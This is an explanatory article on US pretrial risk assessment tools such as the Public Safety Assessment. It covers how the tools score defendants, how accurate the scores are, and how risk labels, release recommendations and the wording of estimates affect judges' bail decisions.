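# Risk scores in bail decisions: how predictions are presented to judges and what judges do with them

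## The bail decision and how a risk tool scores a defendant

In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. This is called the bail decision, or pretrial release decision. Because the case has not reached a verdict and the law presumes the defendant innocent, the judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether police will arrest the defendant for something new in the meantime. A pretrial risk assessment tool uses the defendant's record to compute a risk score, a number that ranks the chance of each kind of failure. Many courts give the judge such a score, often with a release recommendation, and leave the decision to the judge.

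American jails take in more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and the judge typically has a few minutes for each, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), a defence of the tools. How useful a score is to a judge in that time depends on what information went into it and how often similar scores have been right.

### The first appearance hearing

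Judges usually make the bail decision at a hearing called the first appearance. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. They take place on weekday afternoons in a secure courtroom attached to the county jail, before a judge called a commissioner. One prosecutor handles all the day's cases, and one public defender represents nearly all the defendants. Defendants attend in person but do not ordinarily address the court.

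The judge has usually already read the charges and the sworn police account. The prosecutor discusses the charges, the incident and the defendant's criminal record. The defender points out anything in these that favours the client, then describes the client's home, family and work in the county, using information an assistant gathered in a jail interview that morning. Sometimes the judge asks a question or looks up a past case on a desktop computer. Each case takes three to seven minutes, and a session of 90 to 150 minutes covers about 20 to 40 defendants.

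Defendants elsewhere often have less help. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) surveyed 89 counties and two independent cities. Only 45% reported having defence lawyers at first appearance, and in 53% of counties the lawyers did not meet their clients beforehand.

A Dane County judge makes two main decisions. The first is whether to set a signature bond, under which the defendant promises to return and deposits nothing, or a cash bond, under which the defendant stays in jail until someone deposits the full amount. Wisconsin also has a procedure for holding a person without any bond, but officials regard it as too burdensome to use, so a high cash bond serves the same purpose. The second decision is how to supervise the defendant after release, which can include regular phone calls, office visits, drug tests or GPS monitoring. From 2012 to 2016, 72% of arrestees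 in the county received only a signature bond while their cases were open.

When deciding bail, judges consider two legal aims, the defendant's return to court and the safety of other people, and states give judges different powers to pursue each. In Wisconsin, a judge may set a cash bond only in the amount the judge finds necessary to secure the defendant's appearance. The risk of serious bodily harm to the community, or of pressure on witnesses, can justify other conditions of release but not a larger sum. The statute also lists factors for the judge to consider, including the gravity of the charges, the possible penalty, earlier convictions, other pending cases and past bail violations. Greiner and colleagues report that, in practice, the choice between signature and cash bond depended mainly on the risk that the defendant would miss the next hearing.

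New Jersey has moved much further away from money bail. Its judges imposed it in 102 of 44,383 cases in 2018, according to a Public Policy Institute of California report reproduced in a later revision of the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017).

### From early point scales to actuarial tools

Efforts to make release decisions more systematic began long before today's tools. In 1961 the Vera Foundation in New York started the Manhattan Bail Project, whose staff interviewed arrested people, gave them points for local ties such as a job, a family and a settled address, and recommended release without payment for those with enough points. Judges released a much larger share of the people recommended to them than of a comparison group whose recommendations the staff withheld. In Philadelphia in the early 1980s, researchers and judges drew up bail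 guidelines, a grid that combined the seriousness of the charge with a statistical estimate of risk, and tested them by randomly assigning judges to work with or without the grid. New York still has its own tool, which uses eight factors. The city's pretrial agency, CJA, updated the tool's underlying court data in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026). The most widely documented tool today is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky adopted in 2013. *Implementing the PSA*, a list with entries up to 2026 from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the tool's rules and guides, shows the PSA in use throughout Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah and in another 148 counties and cities. In the Pretrial Justice Institute's 2019 survey, two in three counties reported using a risk tool of some kind.

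Almost all of these tools are actuarial: they apply a fixed formula, derived from past cases, in the way an insurer sets a premium. The researchers who build one collect records of people whom courts released, because only those people had the chance to miss a hearing or commit a new offence. They then look for the facts, known at the time of the hearing, that best separated those who failed from those who did not. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

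log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … 

Here p is the chance of an outcome such as a missed court date, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x stands for one fact about the defendant, such as 1 for a pending charge and 0 for none, and the weights b are those that best fit the past cases. Raising the number e to the power b gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that fact multiplies the odds. If 20% of people without a pending charge miss court, their odds are 0.25. With an odds ratio of 2, a pending charge raises the odds to 0.5, or a chance of 33%.

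Court staff can't easily work with such weights, so developers simplify them. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, the PSA's weights appear to be odds ratios rounded to the nearest whole number. This loses some information. Odds ratios are multiplied in the regression but points are added, so the point total is a rough index for ranking people and no longer a probability. The review finds that most risk tools in use rely on older statistics of this kind, despite frequent talk of artificial intelligence. The only clear exception it identifies is a machine-learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

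### The PSA's nine factors

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the research behind the PSA. It wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the country without an interview with the defendant. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes a data set of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, though later accounts put the number used to build the tool at about 750,000.

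The tool predicts three outcomes. Failure to appear (FTA) means that the defendant misses a pretrial hearing and the court issues a warrant or similar order in response. New criminal activity (NCA) is any new arrest while on release, including by citation or summons, and new violent criminal activity (NVCA) is such an arrest for a violent offence. The points in the table below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The nine factors take up eleven rows because two of them also appear in a combined or modified form.

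| Fact about the defendant | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
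| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two), 2 (three or more) |
| Missed pretrial hearing in past two years | 2 (one), 4 (two or more) | 1 (one), 2 (two or more) | – |
| Missed pretrial hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Highest possible total** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

Some of the rules for using the table matter as much as the points in it. The tool counts only the adult record, according to the Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). A prior sentence to incarceration counts if it was for 14 days or more, according to *PSA Scoring Grids*, a summary from NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the three results into one. It also forbids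 them to score the tool by hand, because of the risk of error.

Software then converts the raw FTA and NCA points into separate levels from 1 to 6, and the NVCA points into a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

| Level | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 (no flag) |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 (no flag) |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 3 (no flag) |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 4 (flag) |
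| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 6–7 (flag) |

The developers grouped neighbouring point totals into one level when they found no difference in how people with those totals behaved. Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain in *Evidence to Move Forward*, their study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, that people with three FTA points, for instance, missed court about as often as people with four.

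In an invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft. He has a pending drug charge, one earlier misdemeanor conviction that ended in a fine, and one missed hearing last year.

- His FTA total is 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. That makes 4 points, or level 4.
- His NCA total is 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. That makes 7 points, or level 5.
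- His NVCA total is 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. Two points raise no flag.

A small change in the facts can affect some of these results and not others. If a court had dismissed the drug charge a week before the arrest, his NCA level would fall from 5 to 3, but his FTA level would stay at 4. If the police had arrested him for robbery, a violent offence, both levels would stay the same, but he would have 4 NVCA points and a violence flag. Those points and the flag can depend on a police officer's wording, because some first appearances in Dane County take place before the prosecutor has filed charges, and the assessment is then based on the charges the police recommend.

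The defendant's job, family and address, which earned people points in Manhattan in 1961, do not affect his PSA scores. A judge hears about them only from the lawyers. A separate local table, the decision-making framework (DMF), converts the scores into a release recommendation.

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known proprietary alternative. The private company Equivant, formerly Northpointe, distributes it, and the product range includes a pretrial assessment, as Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* notes. A defence lawyer can use the table above to recompute a client's PSA scores and find a mistake, but this is much harder with COMPAS because Equivant publishes little about how it calculates the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the method concluded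 that it comes close to a weighted sum, so the undisclosed formula may be fairly ordinary. COMPAS is famous largely because of a dispute, begun by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, over whether its scores are biased against Black defendants.

### How accurate the scores are

A judge can make two kinds of mistake at a bail hearing. A false positive is restricting someone who would have complied if released. A false negative is releasing someone who then misses court or is rearrested before trial. False negatives are easier to see because they leave a warrant or a police report, whereas a person in jail cannot show that they would have complied. Any threshold rule, such as "detain from level 5 upwards", trades one mistake against the other, because a lower threshold produces more false positives and a higher one produces more false negatives. The right threshold depends on how much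 value is placed on liberty and safety, which cannot be determined from statistics.

A risk score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed rates, so that about one in ten defendants with a stated 10% risk fails. The PSA's levels have no stated probabilities, so a court has to find the rates at each level from its own records. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, calculated these rates for 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. At the lowest FTA level, 90% of released defendants appeared in court, compared with 48.5% at the highest. The share without a new offence fell from 92% at the lowest NCA level to about 60% at the highest.

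These differences are large, and a judge would want to know about them. But if the judges had jailed everyone at the highest failure-to-appear (FTA) level to prevent missed hearings, nearly half of the people jailed would have attended all their hearings if released. The rates come only from people whom judges chose to release, so they may not hold for those who stayed in jail.

Researchers more often report a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. Suppose two released defendants miss court, with scores of 5 and 3, and two appear, with scores of 4 and 2. There are four ways to pair a person who missed court with one who appeared. The person who missed court has the higher score in three of them (5 against 4, 5 against 2 and 3 against 2),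 so the AUC is 0.75. A score that ranks people no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUC of 1.

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies available by the end of 2018, covering six pretrial tools, and judged the tools' validity typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values ran from 0.64 to 0.73. The ratings depend on a grading scale common in this field, which Sacramento County Probation (2022) sets out: 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is good, and 0.71 or above is excellent. If there are no ties, a "good" tool with an AUC of 0.64 incorrectly ranks 36 in 100 pairs made up of one defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who did not.

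Later studies have not changed these findings much, but they show how much results depend on the place. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, a 2021 study of the PSA found an AUC of 0.64 for both FTA and NCA, and a 2024 follow-up found values from 0.58 to 0.69 across the three outcomes. Policy Research, which recently completed a three-year study of pretrial practice, found no tool clearly better than the rest. It also found that one common tool failed to predict missed hearings among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a population that earlier validation studies had not included.

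An AUC of 0.64 or 0.73 is less useful for a single defendant than it seems, because the judge needs to know that person's chance of failing rather than which of two people is riskier. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so two courts can have the same AUC even if 20% of people at level 4 miss hearings in one and 40% in the other. For the 21-year-old above, the useful figure would be the share of released defendants at FTA level 4 in that court who missed a hearing. Lovins and Magnuson warn that the PSA gives no actual probability for a single person, and even that share describes a group whose members differ in ways the nine factors leave out, such as illness, work shifts or distance to the courthouse.

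A good AUC is least likely to mean a useful warning when a tool predicts violence, because violence is rare. Typically 1% to 3% of released people, or fewer, are arrested for a new violent crime before trial, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who hold that tools predict such arrests much better than chance. Even then, a flag can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 released people will be arrested for a violent crime before trial, and that a tool flags 10 of them along with 98 of the other 980. The flag's AUC is 0.70, which counts as good, but 98 of the 108 people flagged will not be arrested for violence.

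The real flag has often performed worse than this invented one. Its AUC in the 2021 Bernalillo County study was 0.57. Lovins and Magnuson describe the flag as unreliable and prone to overstating risk in Multnomah County. Court officials there had staff keep calculating it for research but left it off the report that judges receive.

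## Predictions, risk labels and release recommendations

When Multnomah County left the violence flag off the judge's report, it changed what judges saw without changing how the tool worked. Every court that uses a risk tool chooses what to show judges, and it can present the tool's result in three forms. A prediction is an estimated probability, such as a 20% chance that the defendant will miss court. A risk label is a word or mark that stands for a range of scores, such as "moderate" or a violence flag. A release recommendation is an action, such as release on a signature bond.

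Records of past cases can supply the prediction, but people have to decide which range of risk each label covers and how much risk justifies recommending restrictions on a person who has not been convicted. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that people usually call all of this "the algorithm", although many different recommendations are compatible with the same predictions.

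### How much risk justifies restriction

Let p be the probability that a defendant will fail if released. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (releasing someone who then fails) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (restricting someone who would have complied). Assume for now that restriction prevents all misconduct. A judge who releases the defendant makes an error with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. A judge who restricts the defendant makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

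p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive. Two judges who held these views would disagree about a defendant with a 30% risk, even if both accepted the prediction.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a missed hearing must be, compared with jailing someone needlessly, for a given rule to make sense. In the New Mexico felony cases described earlier, about 51.5% of released defendants at the highest failure-to-appear (FTA) level missed court. Jailing everyone at that level makes sense only if a missed hearing is at least 0.94 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. At the lowest level, where 10% missed court, a missed hearing would have to be at least nine times as bad.

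The formula assumes that restriction prevents all misconduct, which makes the cut-off too low. A defendant can pay a cash bond and still miss court. If restriction prevents only half of the failures, the cut-off for a judge who weighs the errors at four to one rises from 20% to 33%. The formula also counts no harm from jailing someone who would have failed. If jail harms everyone held there equally, the cut-off is C_FP / C_FN, or 25%, still assuming that restriction prevents all misconduct.

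These harms also vary from person to person. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A night in jail or a weekly office visit does much less harm. A missed hearing does less harm than a violent crime, so one cut-off cannot serve for all three outcomes that the PSA predicts. State law can also limit which risks a judge may consider when setting bail. Wisconsin judges could not raise a cash bond because of the risk of a new crime until voters amended the state constitution in April 2023, and they can now do so only for people accused of violent crimes.

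### What a label leaves out

Before it adopted the PSA, Kentucky used its own tool, which had 12 yes-or-no questions. According to McKay, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, while a prior misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Court employees called pretrial officers gave judges the label over the phone but not the total.

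The 21-year-old from the previous section was arrested for a minor theft and had a pending charge, a misdemeanor conviction and a missed hearing. He would get 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, which is moderate. A history of drug abuse would bring him to 13, which is still moderate. If the officer also could not verify that he had a sufficient means of support, he would have 14 points and the judge would hear "high". The judge would hear "moderate" for a person with 6 points as well as for a person with 13.

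The labels also had no stated probabilities, so, as Albright notes, a judge could tell that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one, but not how likely either was to fail. The labels still seem to have affected decisions. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) compared cases just below and just above the line between low and moderate. In spring 2011, before Kentucky had recommendations, defendants on the low side were 6.7 percentage points more likely to get bail that required no money.

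A label for a rare event can be informative and still be wrong about most of the people it marks, as in the earlier example of a violence flag. Suppose that police arrest 5% of all released defendants for a new violent crime, and 10% of those with a flag. A judge who sees only the word "violence" cannot tell that nine in ten flagged people will not be arrested for a violent crime. By the formula above, jailing everyone with a flag is worthwhile only if a violent crime is at least nine times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. Many people would accept that ratio. If the average were 2% and the flagged rate 4%, the judge would see the same flag, but the ratio would have to be 24 to 1.

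### From scores to a recommended action

The decision-making framework (DMF) is the local table that converts PSA scores into a recommendation. Greiner and colleagues explain that the DMF can differ in every jurisdiction, even though the scoring is the same everywhere. Local officials write it to reflect their policies and values, state law and their resources. In Dane County's trial, judges in the treated group received a paper printout for each case that combined the PSA results with the DMF's advice on release and supervision.

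A simple invented table shows how such a framework works. It leaves out the violence flag, which would need another rule in a real framework.

| | NCA level 1–2 | NCA level 3–4 | NCA level 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FTA level 1–2** | Signature bond | Signature bond | Signature bond, phone calls |
| **FTA level 3–4** | Signature bond | Signature bond, phone calls | Signature bond, office visits |
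| **FTA level 5–6** | Signature bond, phone calls | Signature bond, office visits | Cash bond |

The 21-year-old has an FTA level of 4 and a new criminal activity (NCA) level of 5, so this table recommends a signature bond with office visits. A neighbouring county with no staff to run office visits might recommend a cash bond for the same levels. He would then face a harsher recommendation there, even though his scores and behaviour were the same. Court records can show how often people with each combination of levels miss court or face new charges, but officials still have to decide what to recommend for them.

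New York City's assessment bases its recommendation on a single score, whereas courts using the PSA may not combine its three results under its rules. *How well does CJA's pretrial release assessment work?* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) introduces an online version of the city's assessment that shows how each of the eight factors contributes to the final score and how that score guides the recommendation. CJA also interviews defendants, which the PSA does not require. CJA makes no recommendation in some cases because of the charges, the person's history or other factors.

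From 2021 to 2023 the city's assessment recommended release on recognizance, the equivalent of a signature bond, in 88% of cases, according to a Data Collaborative for Justice study that the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) summarises. Judges followed that recommendation in 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent ones. Because nearly nine in ten people receive the same recommendation, it does little to help a judge distinguish one defendant from another, and if it changes decisions, it probably does so for some other reason.

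### Kentucky adds recommendations to its predictions

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which affects judges. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its legislature wanted to reduce a growing jail and prison population, and in June 2011 a new law advised judges not to set money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk label. The law gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the advice only had to give the pretrial officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The scoring formula and labels stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013.

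The line at 14 points was a policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting bail without money, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32% of cases. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4. A line at 2 would have pushed judges to be stricter, using the same predictions.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions. The same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so the 2025 version leaves those offences out. Her first method compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, for which the advice stayed the same. In the 2024 version, the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail by 15 percentage points, or about half, from a base of 31%. The share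 did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants.

Her second method compares defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 13.7 points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of this gap came from the labels themselves, and part came from felony convictions, which were more common above the line. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 7.6 points as the effect of the recommendation.

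The law also required judges to consider the risk labels, so this estimate may partly reflect some judges hearing the labels for the first time. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap at that line was 6.7 percentage points before the law and 8.3 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 81% of cases. Correcting for this lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation from 7.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The comparison rate, for defendants who scored 14 points, was 16%.

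The 2025 version therefore treats the 50% increase as an upper bound and puts the effect of the recommendation at 30–40% for cases near the line. These figures depend on less than three months of data from before the law, and the correction assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both lines. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as under revision for an economics journal.

Another of her checks, which almost entirely avoids the problem of the labels, covers people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Lenient bail for this group rose by about 15 points. New information about risk can hardly explain the rise, because a judge does not need a label to see that these people are low risk.

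Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who takes the blame. As noted earlier, a mistaken release is easier to see than a mistaken detention, so judges have more reason to fear it. In her model, judges weigh only the damage to their reputation, and they set money bail when

p > (chance that money bail leads to jail) × (cost to the judge of jailing) / (cost to the judge of misconduct after lenient bail).

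Suppose that half of the people given money bail stay in jail, and that a judge considers the blame for misconduct four times as bad as jailing someone. The cut-off is 0.5 × 1/4, or 12.5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the cut-off doubles to 25% and the judge releases more people without money bail, even though the prediction p has not changed. Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

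Her results fit this account but do not prove it. Judges may have been respecting the legislature's wishes rather than avoiding criticism, and court records cannot show which. Some evidence from elsewhere also suggests that fear of blame influences judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so there is no sign that the judges were using the advice more skilfully. However, they may have wanted to look tough regardless of the advice.

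Despite the effect on bail conditions, the statewide release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The 2024 version of Albright's paper found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same scores.

### When departing from the advice has its own cost

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out mathematically what happens if judges mind a mistake more when they made it by going against a recommendation. In their model, a designer chooses when the tool recommends release or detention. A judge sees the recommendation and also has information the tool lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. Both initially weigh the two errors the same way, so without the judge's added aversion they would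 use the cut-off derived above.

Let D_FN be the extra cost to the judge of releasing someone against advice to detain, if that person then fails. Let D_FP be the extra cost of detaining someone against advice to release, if that person would have complied. The judge now has two cut-offs:

- after advice to detain, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D_FN)
- after advice to release, (C_FP + D_FP) / (C_FP + C_FN + D_FP)

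With C_FP = 1 and C_FN = 4, the original cut-off is 20%. If D_FN is 5, the cut-off after advice to detain falls to 1/10, or 10%. If D_FP is 1, the cut-off after advice to release rises to 2/6, or 33%. Suppose a judge has considered everything, including the tool's advice to detain, and puts the defendant's risk at 15%. Under the original cut-off, the defendant should be released, but the judge chooses jail because a mistake against the advice would be worse than an ordinary mistake.

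McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such extra costs might exist. The first is institutional, because a bad outcome attracts more scrutiny if the decision went against official advice. The second is psychological, because people tend to feel a loss from a reference point more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can become that reference point. If people feel losses twice as strongly as gains, D_FN equals C_FN and the cut-off after advice to detain is 1/9, or about 11%.

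The model separates two effects that look the same in court records. A recommendation can improve decisions by giving the judge information about risk, but it can also move the judge's cut-off, which makes decisions worse when measured by the original costs. The second effect is strongest when the judge is unsure what the defendant will do, and disappears when the judge is certain. If the extra costs are large enough, judges follow the recommendation in every case where they might be wrong, and make little use of what they learned at the hearing. Their decisions can then be worse than they would have been without a recommendation.

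The best recommendation to a judge can therefore differ from the best decision a tool could make alone. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the tool each have half of the information about a defendant, and a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken detention. A tool deciding alone should detain anyone whose risk is above 20%, but when advising a judge, it should recommend detention only above 50%. This is because an even split gives the judge the most information, and the judge can then weigh the two kinds of mistake. If judges are also afraid to release defendants whom the tool recommends detaining, it should recommend detention even less often.

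Another option is to leave out the recommendation when the tool is unsure. This gives the judge a third message, "don't know", and removes the extra penalty in the cases where the judge's own information matters most. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if the model's assumptions hold and withholding a recommendation adds no penalty, a tool with this option can always be designed so that the judge and tool together do at least as well as either alone. New York City's assessment also leaves out some recommendations, but it does so because of charges, histories and other circumstances, so these are not necessarily the cases where its prediction is least certain.

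If the judge already sees the full probability, the model implies that the designer should not add an explicit recommendation, because it adds no information and can only distort the decision. A probability alone may also act as a recommendation if a judge reads a high number as advice to detain. In that case, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle range. This loses some information, but in their example, withholding a small range of scores improves decisions overall.

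All of this assumes that the judge and the designer agree about how bad it is to release a defendant who then offends or misses court, compared with detaining one who would have done neither. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the judge and the designer disagree, pressure to follow the advice can improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Kentucky looks like such a case. The legislature wanted less money bail than judges were choosing, and judges had reason to fear the first error, which is visible, more than the second, which is hidden. Also, the law's only recommendations were for leniency, so a judge who released a high-risk defendant was not going against any of them.

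## How the wording and format of a risk estimate affect decisions

A judge's form can give the chance that a defendant will miss court or the chance that the defendant will attend, and it can use a percentage or a phrase such as "3 in 10". In the Policy Research podcast *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (2023), researchers Samantha Zottola and Kamiya Stewart describe the hope that one wording would lead to better decisions, since courts could adopt it easily. Neither their experiment nor a later one found that wording affected bail decisions, although earlier research on clinicians and jurors had given reason to expect it.

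### One estimate in several wordings

Suppose 30% of released defendants with a certain score miss at least one court date. A court could present this in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Failure, percentage | This person has a 30% chance of missing a court date. |
| Success, percentage | This person has a 70% chance of attending every court date. |
| Failure, frequency | 3 in 10 people like this person miss a court date. |
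| Success, frequency | 7 in 10 people like this person attend every court date. |
| Range | This person has a 25% to 35% chance of missing a court date. |
| Label | This person is a moderate risk. |

Researchers call the choice between stating the chance of success and the chance of failure "framing", and the choice between a percentage and a frequency "format". The first four rows all give the same probability. A judge who restricts defendants with more than a 20% chance of failure should also restrict those with less than an 80% chance of success, so switching between the four wordings should not change the decision. If it does, the judge is responding to something other than the risk. A judge can have good reasons to respond differently to the last two rows, because a range adds information about the estimate's precision and a label leaves information out.

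There are two main reasons to expect equivalent wordings to affect people differently. The first is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Describing a risk as a 30% chance of failure, rather than a 70% chance of success, draws attention to the loss. The second is that a frequency may bring real people to mind, since 3 people out of 10 are easier to picture than a 30% chance. *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011) examines framing in another legal setting, the decision to confine someone in a psychiatric hospital.

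### Experiments with people who work in bail courts

Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* that they knew of no earlier study of whether presentation affects pretrial release recommendations. They recruited 246 judges, prosecutors and pretrial services staff. Each read one short paragraph about a man charged with stealing items from a pawn shop. The paragraph gave the kind of information available at a first appearance and the result of a risk tool.

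The researchers randomly varied four features of the paragraph: whether the result gave the chance of success or failure, whether it was a percentage or a frequency, whether the risk was low or high, and whether the man was Black or white. None of the 16 versions described the risk with a word such as "low" or "high", so participants had to judge it from the numbers. They then chose detention, release with conditions (such as bail or electronic monitoring) or release without conditions.

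Neither framing nor format detectably changed participants' choices, either overall or for defendants of one race. The level of risk mattered only for the white man. Participants were more likely to choose release with conditions over release without them when his risk was high. For the Black man, most participants chose release with conditions at either risk level. No wording removed this difference. If the versions were evenly distributed, only about 60 people saw each combination of race and risk level, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

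Participants responded to the white man's risk level, so at least in his case they read and used the numbers. The lack of a wording effect therefore can't be because everyone ignored the estimate.

In the Policy Research podcast, Zottola says one study is not enough to settle whether presentation matters. She and Stewart still prefer to state the chance of success, which they think reduces the stigma attached to defendants. An organisation that helps courts adopt one of the most widely used tools also recommends this. Courts can accept the argument about stigma without expecting the wording to change how many people judges release.

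Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested whether giving a risk estimate as a range instead of a single percentage affects release decisions. They gave 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers across the United States a written case with a risk estimate of 30%, 40%, 50%, or 30% to 50%, and varied whether the offence was violent. In an earlier talk on the study, *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, Rodriguez explains that participants chose between release on recognizance and release on bond, and rated how likely they were to release the defendant on a scale from 1% to 100%. The form of the estimate had no significant effect on decisions, whether or not the offence was violent.

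Decisions also did not differ significantly between the single values of 30% and 50%, even though a defendant with a 50% risk is two-thirds more likely to fail. Participants' written explanations suggest why. They most often mentioned the facts of the case, followed by the defendant's risk. Ties to the community and criminal history were also common, but participants seldom referred to the actual percentage. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye conclude that participants either interpreted the value subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk.

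Two participants could both write that they released someone because of "low risk" and mean different things. One might consider 40% low because most people with that estimate succeed on release, while the other might be thinking of the defendant's steady job and ignoring the percentage. If many participants ignore the percentage, replacing it with a range will make little difference. Participants also saw a risk level alongside the estimate, which may have given them a simpler cue to follow.

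The sample makes it harder to apply these results to judges. Rodriguez emailed the survey to government offices and professional associations and asked them to forward it. The largest group of participants was defence lawyers, whose job is to argue for release whatever the risk estimate. The participants were experienced, though. They had handled pretrial cases for an average of 11 years, and 52% saw risk assessments every day.

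### Earlier findings from clinicians and jurors

The best-known evidence that format matters comes from a survey of mental health professionals. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent questionnaires to the 1,487 members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry and received 409 replies. Participants read summaries of real hospital cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge.

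Clinicians' estimates of a patient's risk depended on the scale provided. They gave lower estimates when the scale offered more choices among small probabilities, and instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove the effect. They also gave lower estimates, on average, when answering with frequencies instead of probabilities. For a given likelihood, however, they considered the patient more dangerous if they had answered with a frequency. When clinicians were instead given an estimate, as judges are, a frequency again made the patient seem much more dangerous than a comparable probability did, apparently because it brought more frightening images to mind.

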